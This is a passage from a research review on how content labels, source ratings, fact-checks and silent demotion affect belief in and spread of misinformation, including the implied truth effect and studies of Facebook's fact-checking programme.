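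Articles with the simpler message fell by as many as 25 places, on average, in a ranking of 300. Matias had worried that they would rise, because the extra comments would make them look popular. Reddit's first page usually shows fewer than ten articles, so a 25-place fall would hide an article from many readers. Those who still found it would see a message encouraging them to check it.

The finding is tentative, though. Matias found no significant effect on ranking in the preregistered analysis, and the fall appeared only in a later analysis that accounted for competition between treated articles. The message that mentioned voting had no clear effect on rank, even though both messages lowered the articles' vote scores. Matias did not measure belief, and asking readers to check a story is milder than telling them it is false.

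### Source ratings in feeds and search results

In *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality*, Aslett, Guess and colleagues (2022) had already tested notices attached to individual links, and they did ask about beliefs. They used NewsGuard, a browser extension that shows journalists' ratings of news sites. The journalists score each site from 0 to 100 using nine criteria, such as whether it repeatedly publishes false content and whether it corrects its errors. Sites that score 60 or more get a green shield, and lower-scoring sites get a red one. The shields appear beside links in search results and social media feeds, and users can click them to read more about the source.

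The experiment began in late May 2020 with 3,862 American adults. Aslett and colleagues offered a randomly chosen group an incentive to install the extension. After three to four weeks, 3,337 participants completed a second survey, and 968 had also agreed to let the researchers record which websites they visited.

The ratings did not measurably change what people read. Participants with the extension visited about as many unreliable sites as those without it, and the average quality of their news stayed much the same.

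Participants judged five widely circulated statements about the Black Lives Matter movement and five about Covid-19, of which three in each set were false. The extension had no detectable effect on belief in the false statements. It did not affect belief in the true ones either, so the red shields did not seem to make people sceptical of everything.

The experiment could have detected an average change in survey answers of about 0.065 standard deviations. However, the paper gives conflicting figures for how many people in the treatment group used the extension. It reports that 95% passed a check at the start and 80% passed both that check and one near the end, but also that only 57% of those who stayed in the study installed it. If the 57% figure is right, an average change of 0.065 would correspond to about 0.11 standard deviations among actual users, which is still small.

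This result is harder for defenders of labels to dismiss than DuckDuckGo's, because the shield sat beside the link, used an obvious colour and came with an explanation for anyone who wanted one. But it rated the source, not the claim. A person who had heard a false statement about Covid-19 from a neighbour would not learn that it was false from a red shield on a website.

Many participants may also have seen few red shields. More than 65% of those whose browsing the researchers recorded had visited no unreliable news site in the weeks before the experiment, and the median participant spent only a few seconds a day on Google's results pages. The researchers could not record which labels people saw without clicking. This limited exposure makes it hard to say how the labels would affect people who read a lot of misinformation, and the null result on Facebook and Instagram has the same limitation.

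Aslett and colleagues looked separately at the tenth of participants with the least reliable news diets. Their average reliability score rose by 5.4% while the extension was active, and was 8.6% above its earlier level in the first two weeks of July, after the free version had stopped colouring the shields. The researchers suggest that these people had gradually learned which sources to avoid. That would explain why the improvement outlasted the ratings, but the group was only about 97 of 968 people, and the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance. The improvement was in what these people read, and the study does not show that they gave up any false beliefs.

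### Field tests since then

These ratings date from 2020, and there seems to be no later field experiment that showed people source labels and then measured their beliefs. A survey experiment from May 2022, *State media tagging does not affect perceived tweet accuracy*, suggests that one reason source labels can fail is that people don't notice them. The small grey tags that Twitter put on state-run accounts did not reduce belief in false posts. Depending on the tag's wording, only 15% to 31% of participants correctly remembered the one they had seen, compared with 52% for a larger fact-check label on the post, which did reduce belief. An earlier study of RT videos, *State media warning labels can counteract the effects of foreign disinformation* (2020), also found that a label helped only when it was prominent.

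*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) later tested something close to DuckDuckGo's news module over a much longer period. A browser extension altered people's Facebook, Reddit and X feeds around the 2024 US election. One of the study's five treatments added posts from 95 credible news organisations, until news made up as much as 15% of the feed. The researchers then showed participants five recent headlines, two of them altered to be false, and asked which events had happened.

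The added news did not significantly improve people's answers, which surprised Stray and colleagues. Only 3,739 of the 9,386 people in the study completed the last survey, so the study could have missed a gain of less than about a tenth of a standard deviation. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so people could still see their usual feeds on their phones. Even so, the result weakens the case that people will correct their own beliefs if a platform simply shows them more good journalism. It is weaker evidence about a system like VICTOR, which matches verified articles to the false story a person has read, because the added news was chosen to suit each user's interests. Since the test used only recent headlines, it does not show whether the added news corrected older false beliefs.

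*Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds* (van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result for informing users. The study tried to teach Instagram users, in their real feeds, to recognise manipulation before they met it. In a quiz on Instagram with 806 participants, treated users were 21 percentage points better than the control group at identifying manipulation in a news headline, and the effect lasted for five months. But a person who recognises a manipulative headline may still believe its claim, and the study did not test whether users abandoned false beliefs they already held.

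Limited access to platforms remains a large obstacle to an experiment comparing how demotion and labels affect belief. Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues (2026), in *Open Platform Field Experiments*, point out that companies run many experiments but seldom disclose them, and collaborate with only a few outside academics. The review proposes using open networks such as Bluesky, where researchers can build their own feeds and moderation services without the company's help. With participants' consent, they could include groups that the Meta experiment lacked, such as people who see false posts with labels. Bluesky's users are not typical of the public, but such an experiment could at least measure demotion and labels by the same outcome.

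## What labels do to belief, and what a missing label suggests

The field tests of panels and source ratings found little effect on clicks or beliefs, but none of those notices told people that a particular claim was false. Labels on individual posts can do that, and researchers have tested them on many thousands of people, though mostly in surveys rather than on live platforms.

### How far a label reduces belief

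*Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers* (Martel and Rand, 2024) combined the results of 21 experiments with 14,133 participants in the United States. Each participant judged between 12 and 36 headlines, some true and some false. A control group saw no labels, while the treatment group saw fact-checkers' warnings on most of the false headlines. Ten of the experiments asked how accurate the headlines were, and 11 asked whether participants would share them.

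On average, the labels reduced belief in false headlines by 27.6% and willingness to share them by 24.7%. These are relative reductions, so if 30% of readers would believe a headline without a label, about 22% would believe it with one.

Martel and Rand also tested whether labels fail with people who distrust fact-checkers. They developed an eight-question measure of trust and checked it in a separate survey of 1,000 people. Republicans trusted fact-checkers less than Democrats did, and the gap was wider among people who knew more about the news and scored higher on analytic thinking. Even among participants who trusted fact-checkers least, labels cut belief in false headlines by 12.9% and sharing by 16.7%.

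The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Online Fact-Checker Labels Work* (2024), a summary of the research, lists several possible reasons why labels work even on people who distrust fact-checkers. People may accept a verdict on one headline while thinking that fact-checkers choose their targets unfairly. Some Republicans may express distrust mainly out of loyalty to their party. A warning may also prompt sceptical readers to reread a headline and notice for themselves that something is wrong.

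In the worked example, a label that cut belief by 30% did better than demotion once more than a third of the later audience already held the belief. With a cut of 27.6%, that threshold is 36%. With a cut of 12.9%, the average among people who distrust fact-checkers, it rises to 61%. Labels are therefore less likely to outperform demotion in that group, though they still reduce belief. The true threshold could be higher still, because the 12.9% average includes people who didn't already believe the headline.

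Surveys probably overstate the effect of labels, since participants have to look at each headline to answer a question about it. Users of a real feed scroll past most posts and may miss a small label, as many people missed Twitter's tags on state-run accounts. Even in surveys, labels don't always have a measurable effect. Zhang, a communication researcher at the University of Iowa, tested two kinds of Twitter label on false posts about immigration and found no direct effect on credibility or willingness to share.

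### Labels on AI-generated images

Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments with a total of 7,579 Americans for *Labeling AI-generated media online*. Each participant saw one social media post with an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had called misleading. Some saw the post without a label, and others saw it with one of several labels. Participants then did an unrelated task to take their minds off the post before rating how much they believed its claim.

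Labels lowered belief by 0.21 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.25 in the second. A shift of that size would move someone from the 50th percentile of belief to about the 41st. The wording made some difference. In the first experiment, labeling the image only as AI-generated lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations, compared with 0.23 for "False" and 0.27 for "Manipulated". The gap between "AI-generated" and "False" could be due to chance. In the second experiment, labeling the image as AI-generated and potentially misleading lowered belief by 0.34 standard deviations.

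Participants were also less willing to share labelled posts, but these effects were smaller (0.15 and 0.11 standard deviations). Labels that said only that AI had made the image had little effect on sharing or other engagement. People may well share a picture they know is fake because they find it funny.

Every post in those experiments was misleading, so Wittenberg and colleagues could not tell whether the labels helped people to judge claims or merely made them doubt any labelled post. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* reports an experiment that could distinguish these effects. In April 2025, 1,354 people in the United States and the EU each judged 24 posts. Twelve posts made true claims and twelve made false ones, and in each set, six posts had AI-generated images and six had images made by people. A control group saw no labels. In one treatment group, every AI-generated image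 was labelled as such, and in another, a third of the images were wrongly labelled or wrongly left unlabelled.

The labels slightly reduced belief in false claims with AI-generated images. Participants correctly rejected 84.9% of these claims when the image had a label and 82.1% when it had none. But the labels offset this benefit by also making people less willing to believe true claims with AI-generated images and more willing to believe false claims with human-made images. People apparently took the label to mean "false" and its absence to mean "true", although it described only how the image was made.

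The researchers measured discernment with the formula

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the share of true claims a person accepts, F is the share of false claims the person accepts, and z converts each share into a position on the normal curve. Someone who accepts 60% of true claims and 40% of false ones scores about 0.51, and someone who accepts the same share of both scores 0. The average was 0.47 in the control group and 0.41 among people who saw labels. The difference is small and only just statistically significant, but it runs in the wrong direction for a measure meant to protect people from misinformation.

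This is a stronger objection to AI labels than to fact-checkers' labels. An AI-generated picture can illustrate a true story, whereas a competent fact-checker rarely calls a true story false. The experiment made AI labels look somewhat worse than they might be in practice, because the researchers could not find enough true posts with AI-generated images and made some by rewriting the captions of false ones. The result should still worry platforms that use AI labels instead of fact-checking.

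### Small tags and warning screens

Making a label harder to miss is an obvious way to strengthen it. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) used a small "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" notice in their first experiment and the word "FALSE" stamped in red across the picture in their second. The small notice lowered the average accuracy rating of false headlines from 0.220 to 0.187 on a scale from 0 to 1, a relative fall of 15%. The red stamp cut the share of false headlines that people would consider sharing from 29.8% to 16.1%, a relative fall of 46%. The two experiments measured different things, so the larger fall cannot be attributed entirely to the stamp. People may avoid sharing a story stamped "FALSE" because they fear looking foolish, whether or not they believe it.

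*Adapting Security Warnings to Counter Online Disinformation* (Kaiser et al., 2021) reported that people routinely ignored small warnings placed alongside content but noticed interstitials and often responded by looking for another source. The experiments measured how people searched for information, not what they came to believe.

Some of an interstitial's benefit may therefore come from turning people away before they see the claim, as demotion does, though an interstitial also tells them why. For people who click through, it is only a larger label, and there is little evidence on how much more it changes their beliefs than a small one does.

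### How long the effect lasts

Most of these experiments measured belief within minutes, so they cannot show whether a label's effect lasts. In the test of the "death panels" rumour, the correction's effect had disappeared after a week, which is a reason for pessimism.

Labels on headlines seem to do slightly better. In *Timing matters when correcting fake news* (2021), Brashier and colleagues showed some people headlines tagged "true" or "false" and asked them a week later, with the tags gone, which headlines were accurate. They made 8.6% fewer errors than people who had seen no tags. It is much less clear whether this small benefit lasts for months.

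A label has an advantage over a correction that people read once, because anyone who sees the post again also sees the label again. Demoting a labelled post means people see these reminders less often, but it also reduces their repeated exposure to the claim.

### Doubt about true news

Labels would not be worth using if they made people distrust accurate reporting, which people already doubt too much. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, analysed 67 articles describing experiments with 194,438 participants in 40 countries. Participants generally rated true news as more accurate than false news, but they were better at recognising false stories as false than true stories as true. An intervention that simply adds doubt therefore worsens the more common error, which is disbelieving true stories.

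Vague warnings can reduce trust in accurate content. Williams-Ceci, Macy and Naaman (2024), in *Misinformation does not reduce trust in accurate search results*, placed banners above mock search results about Covid-19. One banner, which warned that the sources might be unreliable, made people trust accurate results less. The researchers could not establish whether it also reduced trust in the false results, which was its purpose.

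Labels on specific false items look safer than general warnings. *Trustworthiness Evaluations of Search Results* (2023), an earlier draft of the same research, describes an experiment by Clayton and colleagues in which a general warning lowered belief in true headlines but labels on particular false headlines did not. In Pennycook and colleagues' first experiment, people who saw warnings on false headlines rated true ones slightly more accurate than the control group did (0.542 versus 0.530).

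Unlike other labels on specific items, AI labels appear on true content as well as false. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports a survey experiment on a nationally representative sample of UK adults, in which the label made the same material seem less accurate. Whether the text argued for one side or presented both made no significant difference.

### The implied truth experiments

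Belief in true headlines rose slightly, but false headlines without a label also became more believable. Pennycook and colleagues designed their experiments to look for this implied truth effect.

The first experiment, in 2017, had 5,271 participants recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each saw 12 true and 12 false headlines formatted as Facebook posts. The control group saw no labels, while the treatment group saw the "Disputed" notice on six of the false headlines, chosen at random.

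The unlabelled false headlines received an average accuracy rating of 0.229 in the treatment group, against 0.220 in the control group. Both this effect and the effect of the warning labels themselves were tiny. After statistical adjustment, belief in unlabelled headlines rose about a third as much as belief in labelled ones fell. Pennycook and colleagues asked some participants what they thought a missing label meant, and 21.5% said that fact-checkers had verified the headline.

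Those results also went against the idea that political loyalty makes people reject warnings. The notice reduced belief about twice as much for false headlines that suited a participant's politics as for those that did not, presumably because participants believed the first kind more to begin with.

The second experiment, in 2019, tested sharing and a possible remedy. Its 1,568 participants all used social media and were willing to share political content there. Each saw 16 true and 16 false headlines and read that the fact-checking site Snopes had examined 75% of them. A control group saw no labels, a second group saw "FALSE" on 12 of the false headlines, and a third saw those warnings plus "TRUE" on 12 of the true headlines. The table shows how many headlines people would consider sharing.

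| Headline | No labels | "FALSE" labels only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, with a label | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False, without a label | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True, with a label | – | – | 46.0% |
| True, without a label | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |

When the only labels were warnings, people became more willing to share unlabelled false headlines. When true headlines had labels too, this effect disappeared and even reversed slightly. Participants' explanations fit this pattern. With warnings alone, 38.3% thought Snopes had verified the unlabelled headlines, compared with 16.0% when both kinds of label were used.

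Both labelling schemes improved discernment when averaged over labelled and unlabelled headlines, so warnings did better overall than the implied truth effect alone suggests. People would have shared 29.8% of all false headlines when there were no labels, 21.1% when there were only warnings, and 17.0% when there were both kinds of label. For true headlines, the figures were 40.9%, 44.5% and 43.3%.

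But the researchers put warnings on three-quarters of the false headlines, more than any large platform is likely to manage. If the effects on headlines with and without warnings stayed the same, warnings would have to cover about 32% of false headlines to reduce the sharing of false headlines overall. Pennycook and colleagues likewise caution that labelling fewer than a third of false headlines could increase misperceptions.

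Their remedy also has drawbacks. Fact-checkers would have to spend time confirming true stories, and accurate stories they had not checked would be shared less. The table shows that willingness to share unlabelled true headlines fell to 35.2%, from 40.9% when no headlines had labels. A small local newspaper might lose readers simply because no national fact-checker examines its stories.

### When a missing label is evidence

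It is tempting to call the implied truth effect a mistake, but some of the extra trust is rational. Suppose that a share π of items are true, and that fact-checkers label a share c of the false ones and none of the true ones. By Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a claim in the light of new evidence, an item without a label is true with probability

π / (π + (1 − π)(1 − c))

Suppose that 50 of 100 items are false and fact-checkers label 40% of the false ones. They label 20 items and leave 80 unlabelled. Of those 80, 50 are true, so an unlabelled item has a 62.5% chance of being true. A reader who initially gave each item a 50% chance of being true should therefore trust the unlabelled ones more.

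Pennycook and colleagues use a fuller version of this model, in which fact-checkers sometimes make errors. They show that a missing warning should raise a rational reader's belief in a headline, whatever the reader thought of it beforehand. The same reasoning explains why the "TRUE" labels removed the effect. If fact-checkers label equal shares of true and false items, the unlabelled items have the same mix of true and false as the full set, so a missing label is not evidence either way.

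By this standard, participants in both warning groups were right to trust unlabelled headlines more in general, though they erred about particular false ones. In the first experiment, 12 of the 18 headlines without a warning were true. In the second, 16 of the 20 unlabelled headlines were true when the only labels were warnings, and four of the eight were true when there were labels of both kinds.

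Readers trust unlabelled items too much when they overestimate how many false items fact-checkers label. Suppose half of all items are false and fact-checkers label only 4% of those, but readers think they label 40%. Readers will give an unlabelled item a 62.5% chance of being true, when the correct figure is 0.5/0.98, or 51%.

This error determines whether labels do more harm than good. Suppose readers don't believe labelled items and know that fact-checkers label 40% of false items. Their belief in unlabelled items rises from 50% to 62.5%, but their average belief in all false items falls from 50% to 0.6 × 62.5%, or 37.5%, so labels help. If fact-checkers label only 4% while readers still assume 40%, average belief in false items rises to 0.96 × 62.5%, or 60%, and the platform would have done better to label nothing.

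Suppose readers think that fact-checkers label a share k of false items, but the actual share is c. If π is the share of all items that are true, labels raise average belief in false items whenever c is less than (1 − π)k. When half the items are false, this happens if fact-checkers label less than half the share that readers expect. If readers know the actual share, labels never raise their average belief in false items, however few items fact-checkers label.

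The break-even point of about a third shouldn't be treated as fixed, because it assumes that a missing label raises trust just as much when labels are rare. Pennycook and colleagues acknowledge that the effect may shrink if people realise that most headlines go unchecked. If users see a warning only once a month, few may draw any conclusion from posts without one. The model also suggests that telling users plainly how few posts anyone has checked would help, and this would take less work than verifying true stories.

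Delay makes the problem worse for new claims. According to a leaked 2017 email that Pennycook and colleagues cite, Facebook took more than three days to add its "Disputed" notice after fact-checkers rejected a story. Until the notice appeared, the story looked like one that had passed fact-checking.

### Experiments that found no spillover

Altay, Andı and colleagues (2025), in *The small effects of short user corrections on misinformation*, looked for the same effect with comments instead of labels. They showed 3,000 people in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom nine Facebook posts about Covid-19, three true and six false. One group saw no corrections. The others saw comments from other users debunking four of the six false posts, and in one version the comments linked to a news organisation's fact-check.

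The comments reduced belief in the posts they corrected by between 1.2% and 10.8%, depending on the country and the version, but the effect was statistically significant only in India, for the version with a link. The comments had no significant effect on belief in the two uncorrected false posts or in the true ones.

One reason may be that nobody expects ordinary users to check every post. Posts without a critical comment are normal, so readers learn almost nothing when one is missing. In the model, readers think k is close to zero. This would not be true of a platform that advertises a partnership with professional fact-checkers.

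The result also conflicts less with the implied truth experiments than it seems to. Pennycook and colleagues found a rise in belief that would be about 0.03 points on the four-point scale Altay and colleagues used. Comments without links raised belief in the uncorrected false posts by 0.04 points, and comments with links lowered it by 0.06. Neither difference was significant, but the experiment was too small to detect an effect of 0.03 reliably. It is good evidence against a large spillover from user corrections, but hardly any against a small one.

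### Whether a recommendation suggests quality

If a platform demotes false posts silently and labels no posts, viewers have no labelled posts to compare with the rest, so the implied truth effect as Pennycook and colleagues describe it cannot arise. The platform loses this advantage if it labels some false posts and silently demotes others.

Viewers might still treat a recommendation as evidence that a post is true. Suppose they know that half of all posts are false and that demotion keeps 80% of the false ones out of the feed. The formula above then applies with 0.8 in place of c, and a recommended post is true with probability 0.5/0.6, or 83%. Trusting the feed would be reasonable, but it would mislead people who see a false post before the platform has flagged it.

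No experiment seems to test this directly. Such an experiment would have to show people the same false post either as a recommendation or through a plain link, tell some of them that the platform demotes false posts, and then ask everyone whether they believe the claim.

The closest available evidence suggests that people do not treat prominence as a sign of truth. Williams-Ceci and colleagues showed 3,196 people mock search pages, each with ten results about Covid-19 in random order. On some pages, one of the top three results was false. Participants clicked on higher results more often, but they did not trust accurate results more when those ranked higher. They distrusted the false results even near the top. The experiments tested only the order of results on a single page, so people might still trust anything that appears on the page more than something they found elsewhere. Many Americans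 also already had firm views about Covid-19 vaccines by the time of the experiments.

Telling readers that a story was recommended does not seem to make false stories more believable either. Ma, Huang and Dennis (2024), in *Unintended Consequences of Disclosing Recommendations by Artificial Intelligence versus Humans*, labelled news stories as recommended by AI. The label reduced belief in true stories and made no material difference to belief in false ones. However, ordinary feeds don't label their recommendations this way, and drawing attention to the AI may have made people warier.

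Other recent experiments vary recommendations but don't isolate how trust in the recommender affects belief. *Recommended to you* (Geber and Stahel, 2026) compared algorithmic and social recommendations, but it measured what participants thought others approved of and whether they would engage with a post, not whether they believed it. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (2026) describes a miniature social network on which about 1,000 people read feeds chosen by different algorithms and reported their beliefs before and after. Because the feeds contained different posts, any difference in beliefs could come from what people read rather than from trust in the recommender.

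Some users say they trust recommendations. In the survey that accompanied the audit of election videos in *Assessing enactment of content regulation policies*, 14.1% of participants said they trusted the credibility of YouTube's "up next" suggestions to a great extent, and 19.2% said the same of its search results. These users may be a minority, but they would be especially easy to mislead if YouTube recommended a false video before flagging it.

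People who see a post after it is demoted often find it through a friend, whose recommendation may influence them more than the platform's. In *Believing and disseminating fake news*, Dohle, Kelm and Ryba (2026) tested labels and personal recommendations on 455 people with political allegiances. Labels modestly reduced the credibility of fake news, while a personal recommendation tended to make people more willing to share it. A platform that silently demotes a post withdraws its own recommendation but leaves the friend's in place, with no label to counter it.

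## Facebook's fact-checking programme: labels and demotion together

When one of Facebook's partner fact-checkers rates a post false, Facebook shows the post to fewer people and adds a notice to it. The notice leaves readers better off than silent demotion would, but it makes the effect of demotion harder for researchers to isolate. A fall in the post's circulation could come from the demotion, from users who read the notice and decided not to share the post, or from both.

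### What follows a rating

Facebook's fact-checking partners are independent organisations, such as the French news agency Agence France-Presse (AFP). According to the policy brief *Short term policies to fight disinformation*, they choose which claims to check and how, though they can use Facebook's software for detecting false information. After a fact-check, they can directly flag posts on the platform that contain the claim.

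Meta's software then looks for near-identical posts and treats them the same way. It can miss many of them, and those get neither a notice nor a demotion. Columbia Journalism Review's *Five days of Facebook fact checking* found 23 copies of a meme about the murder of a Chicago teenager, only two of which had a fact-check attached. Those two differed from the rest in details such as a white border.

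What happens next depends on the rating. "Altered" is for doctored images and recordings, and "missing context" is for posts that mislead by leaving something out. Meta's *Penalties for sharing fact-checked content* (2025) gives these rules for countries outside the United States, where the company has ended the programme:

| Rating | Notice on the post | Barred from suggestions and adverts | May appear lower in feeds | Counts towards account penalties |
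|---|---|---|---|---|
| False or altered | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Partly false | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Missing context | Yes | Yes | No | No |

An account that repeatedly posts false or altered content faces penalties for 90 days. Meta moves all the account's posts lower in feeds, and lower still if the account keeps posting such content. It also stops recommending the account to others and may warn people who try to follow it. Under Meta's rules, pages, groups and websites also lose the right to advertise and earn money, but Euronews' *Banned but still paid* (2026) reports that disinformation accounts have kept making money on Facebook.

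These account penalties are the part of the programme closest to silent demotion. They demote everything the account posts, and most of those posts have no rating and therefore no notice. People who run a Page or group can look up how fact-checks are affecting it, but existing followers get no such explanation, whether a demoted post is accurate or false but unchecked.

A notice also exposes mistakes made by the fact-checkers and the software. In July 2026, SBS's *How do social media platforms fact-check content, and is it working?* (2026) reported that Meta had flagged correct information about an attack on Kyiv as false. If Meta had only demoted the information, few outsiders could have objected.

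The programme's future is uncertain. Indicator, a publication about online deception, reported in January 2026 that Meta had renewed many fact-checking contracts outside the United States until the end of the year, often for much less money. By September the company was testing Community Notes as a replacement in 16 Latin American countries, while keeping the fact-checkers on during the test (Loupia, 2026, *Meta teste les Community Notes en Amérique latine*).

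### The "Disputed" flag and the 80% claim

Facebook started the programme in December 2016 with five American partners: ABC News, the Associated Press, FactCheck.org, PolitiFact and Snopes, according to a report in Columbia Journalism Review. At first it put a "Disputed" flag on stories the partners rejected. In December 2017 it replaced the flag with related articles, which were links to fact-checks shown beside the false story. The company said that a strong visual flag could entrench people's beliefs, and that in its own tests people shared a false story less when it appeared with related articles than with the flag. Related articles can also offer an alternative explanation, which a one-word flag has no room for.

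The worked example used Facebook's 2018 claim that demotion cut a post's future views by more than 80%. That figure excludes every view before the rating. If a post has already had 90% of the views it would ever get, an 80% cut in the rest removes only 8% of the total.

Facebook also does not seem to have explained what it compared the remaining views with. Posts lose viewers quickly as they age. A post that drew 10,000 views on the day before its rating might have drawn 3,000 on the day after even without demotion, and a simple before-and-after comparison would wrongly attribute that 70% fall to demotion.

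Facebook (2018) also cited outside research, including a study that found interactions with 570 false-news sites on Facebook fell by more than half after the 2016 election. The study supports the claim that Facebook's efforts as a whole had some effect, but it cannot isolate the effect of demotion because Facebook was changing several things at once in those years.

### Eighteen months inside AFP

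Cagé, Gallo and colleagues (2025) had a better basis for comparison in *Fact-Checking and Misinformation*. One of them worked as a fact-checker at AFP Factuel, AFP's French fact-checking unit, for 18 months from December 2021, and recorded the origin, topic and reach of 944 hoax narratives that the unit reviewed. AFP checks only some of the stories that its staff propose at daily editorial meetings, and drops others because the evidence is inconclusive or nobody has time. The dropped stories give some idea of what would have happened to the checked ones without a fact-check.

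The researchers used a method called difference-in-differences, which takes the change in the checked stories and subtracts the change in the unchecked ones:

effect = (C₂ − C₁) − (U₂ − U₁)

C is the circulation of checked stories and U that of unchecked ones, before (1) and after (2) the fact-check. Suppose a checked story falls from 1,200 interactions a day to 644, while a similar unchecked one falls from 1,000 to 500. The checked story lost 556 interactions a day, but judging by the unchecked story, it would have lost 500 of those anyway. The fact-check accounts for the other 56, an 8% reduction from the 700 interactions a day the story would otherwise have had.

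The two stories' different starting levels do not bias the comparison, but the method requires that both would have declined by the same amount if AFP had checked neither. Dropping a story for lack of time is close to random, but dropping one because the evidence was inconclusive is not. A claim that nobody can disprove may stay in circulation longer than an obvious hoax, which would make fact-checking look more effective than it is. If AFP tended to pick stories that were about to take off, fact-checking would look less effective than it is.

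A second difference-in-differences analysis used individual posts within stories that AFP had checked. This holds the subject constant, so differences in how easily hoaxes can be refuted can't distort the result. But users who learn of the verdict from one post may stop sharing other posts with the same claim. If those other posts serve as the comparison, the analysis underestimates the effect.

Fact-checking reduced the circulation of misinformation by about 8%, and stories rated "False" accounted for all the reduction. Publishing a fact-check more than doubled the deletion of posts sharing the story. Users who had shared checked stories also became less likely to share misinformation later.

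The 8% and Facebook's 80% measure different things. Facebook's 80% covers later views of posts it had demoted. The AFP estimate of 8% covers the circulation of misinformation more broadly, including stories with milder ratings, on which fact-checking had no effect.

### Users' reactions or demotion?

According to Indicator, whose writer helped to set up Facebook's programme in 2016, part of the reduction may come from users' behaviour rather than from Facebook's penalties. If users' behaviour accounted for most of the reduction, which is a stronger claim, a platform that dropped the notice would lose most of the benefit. That would weaken the case for silent demotion.

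The deletions are the best evidence that users' reactions matter. Facebook can demote a post without its author noticing, but an author has to know about a fact-checker's verdict to delete a post in response.

The 8% is much weaker evidence. During the study, Facebook put a prominent label and a link on posts rated false and also used the rating to reduce their distribution, so comparing checked stories with unchecked ones measures the combined effect. We can infer little about the separate effects from that total. Let f be the share of a story's remaining circulation that comes from posts with a verdict attached. If demotion cut the circulation of those posts by 80% and users did not react to the label and link at all, an overall fall of 8% would require f to be 0.08/0.8, or 10%. If demotion did nothing and the label and link cut circulation by 45%, f would have to be about 18%. Both values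 are plausible, given how many copies the matching software can miss.

In a randomised experiment during the 2019 European election campaign, reported in *Checking and Sharing Alt-Facts*, Henry, Zhuravskaya and Guriev (2022) showed French Facebook users false statements by a far-right party and offered them the chance to share the statements. Fact-checks reduced sharing by about 45%, whether participants had to view them or could choose to. A verdict can therefore discourage sharing without demotion, even on a subject this partisan. Jay Van Bavel, a psychologist quoted in Scientific American, considers fact-checks less effective at changing people's minds on polarised issues, but people can decline to share a claim they still believe.

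Henry and colleagues also found that each extra click needed to share a statement substantially reduced sharing. Maldita.es' *Fact-checking works* (2024) cites a Meta figure that 59% of Facebook and Instagram users in Spain decide not to share content after a warning that it is false. But the interruption alone may have stopped some of these users, and others might have decided not to share anyway.

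Comparing ratings gives weak evidence about whether notices or demotion reduce circulation. If Facebook's practice during the study resembled its later rules, a "partly false" post could receive both a notice and a demotion, while a "missing context" post received a notice but was not demoted. Cagé and colleagues found no effect on circulation for either rating, which suggests that neither a notice nor a demotion is always enough to reduce it. Users may respond only to a blunt verdict, or Facebook may demote posts heavily only when the verdict is blunt. The study therefore shows fairly firmly that people react to fact-checks, but not that their reactions have more effect than demotion.

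### Why authors delete posts

An author may delete a post because the fact-check was convincing or embarrassing, or to escape a penalty. Facebook has encouraged authors to delete posts for the last reason, telling administrators of penalised groups that deleting false information could help restore the groups' distribution. A deletion therefore shows that the author knew about the verdict, but not that they accepted it.

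The penalties may not be essential, however. On X, notes from other users do not bring strikes like Facebook's. Yet in *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media*, Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2024) found that a note raised the odds of an author deleting a misleading post by 103.4%, roughly another doubling. This suggests that a public correction is enough to make some authors delete misleading posts.

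The decline in later sharing is harder to attribute to the notice. People whose posts Facebook has demoted get fewer likes and comments and may lose interest in posting, which could happen under silent demotion too. By contrast, *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026), a study of X, found that among the quarter of accounts whose earlier posts were the most misleading, misleading posts increased slightly after the first correction. The two studies cover different users and define misinformation differently, but if the contrast is real, the obvious explanation is Facebook's penalties, which give people a reason to stop.

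Deleting a false post stops anyone else from coming across it, as perfect demotion would, but also removes the notice, so people who believed the post and go back to look for it find no correction. Cazzamatta (2026), in *From moderation to chaos*, examined 2,053 debunking articles by 16 of Meta's partners in eight European and Latin American countries. In about 30% of cases the false content was gone, though either the platform or the author could have removed it. Most of the false content had a label or simply remained online.

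### Groups and websites under penalty

Facebook's account penalties make it easier to study demotion on its own, because they affect many posts that carry no notice. Facebook does not publish a list of penalised accounts, so outsiders first have to identify them. Vincent, Théro and Shabayek (2022), in *Measuring the effect of Facebook's downranking interventions against groups and websites*, drew their first sample from groups' own complaints. They noticed that one group had posted a screenshot of Facebook's message about its reduced distribution, then searched for the same wording and found 86 such groups. Nearly all the complaints dated from after 23 February 2021, five months after Facebook announced that it would penalise groups.

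Vincent and colleagues had to guess when the groups and websites in their other samples were penalised. A Facebook employee had told a journalist that two strikes in 90 days could lead to reduced distribution, so the researchers treated a group or website as penalised whenever fact-checkers had rated two of its links false within 90 days. They compared those periods with the rest of the time. For the groups that had complained, they compared the 30 days before the message with the 30 days after it.

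| Accounts | How the researchers identified the penalty | Median change in engagement per post or article |
|---|---|---|
| 81 groups | Administrators posted Facebook's message | −16% |
| 138 groups | Two false links in 90 days | −31% |
| 275 websites | Two false articles in 90 days, among widely shared links | −41% |
| 168 websites, mostly smaller | Two false articles in 90 days, among links of any reach | −47% |

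Notices on individual posts can hardly explain these falls in the groups' engagement. The groups that complained published a median of 14 posts a day, or about 1,300 in 90 days, so a few dozen labelled links would barely change the average. The researchers had no data on views, and they think their guesses about timing made the reductions look smaller than they were. Vincent also heads Science Feedback, a fact-checking organisation that supplied some of the ratings and has Facebook as a customer. Even so, this is reasonable evidence that demotion reduces engagement when most readers get no explanation.

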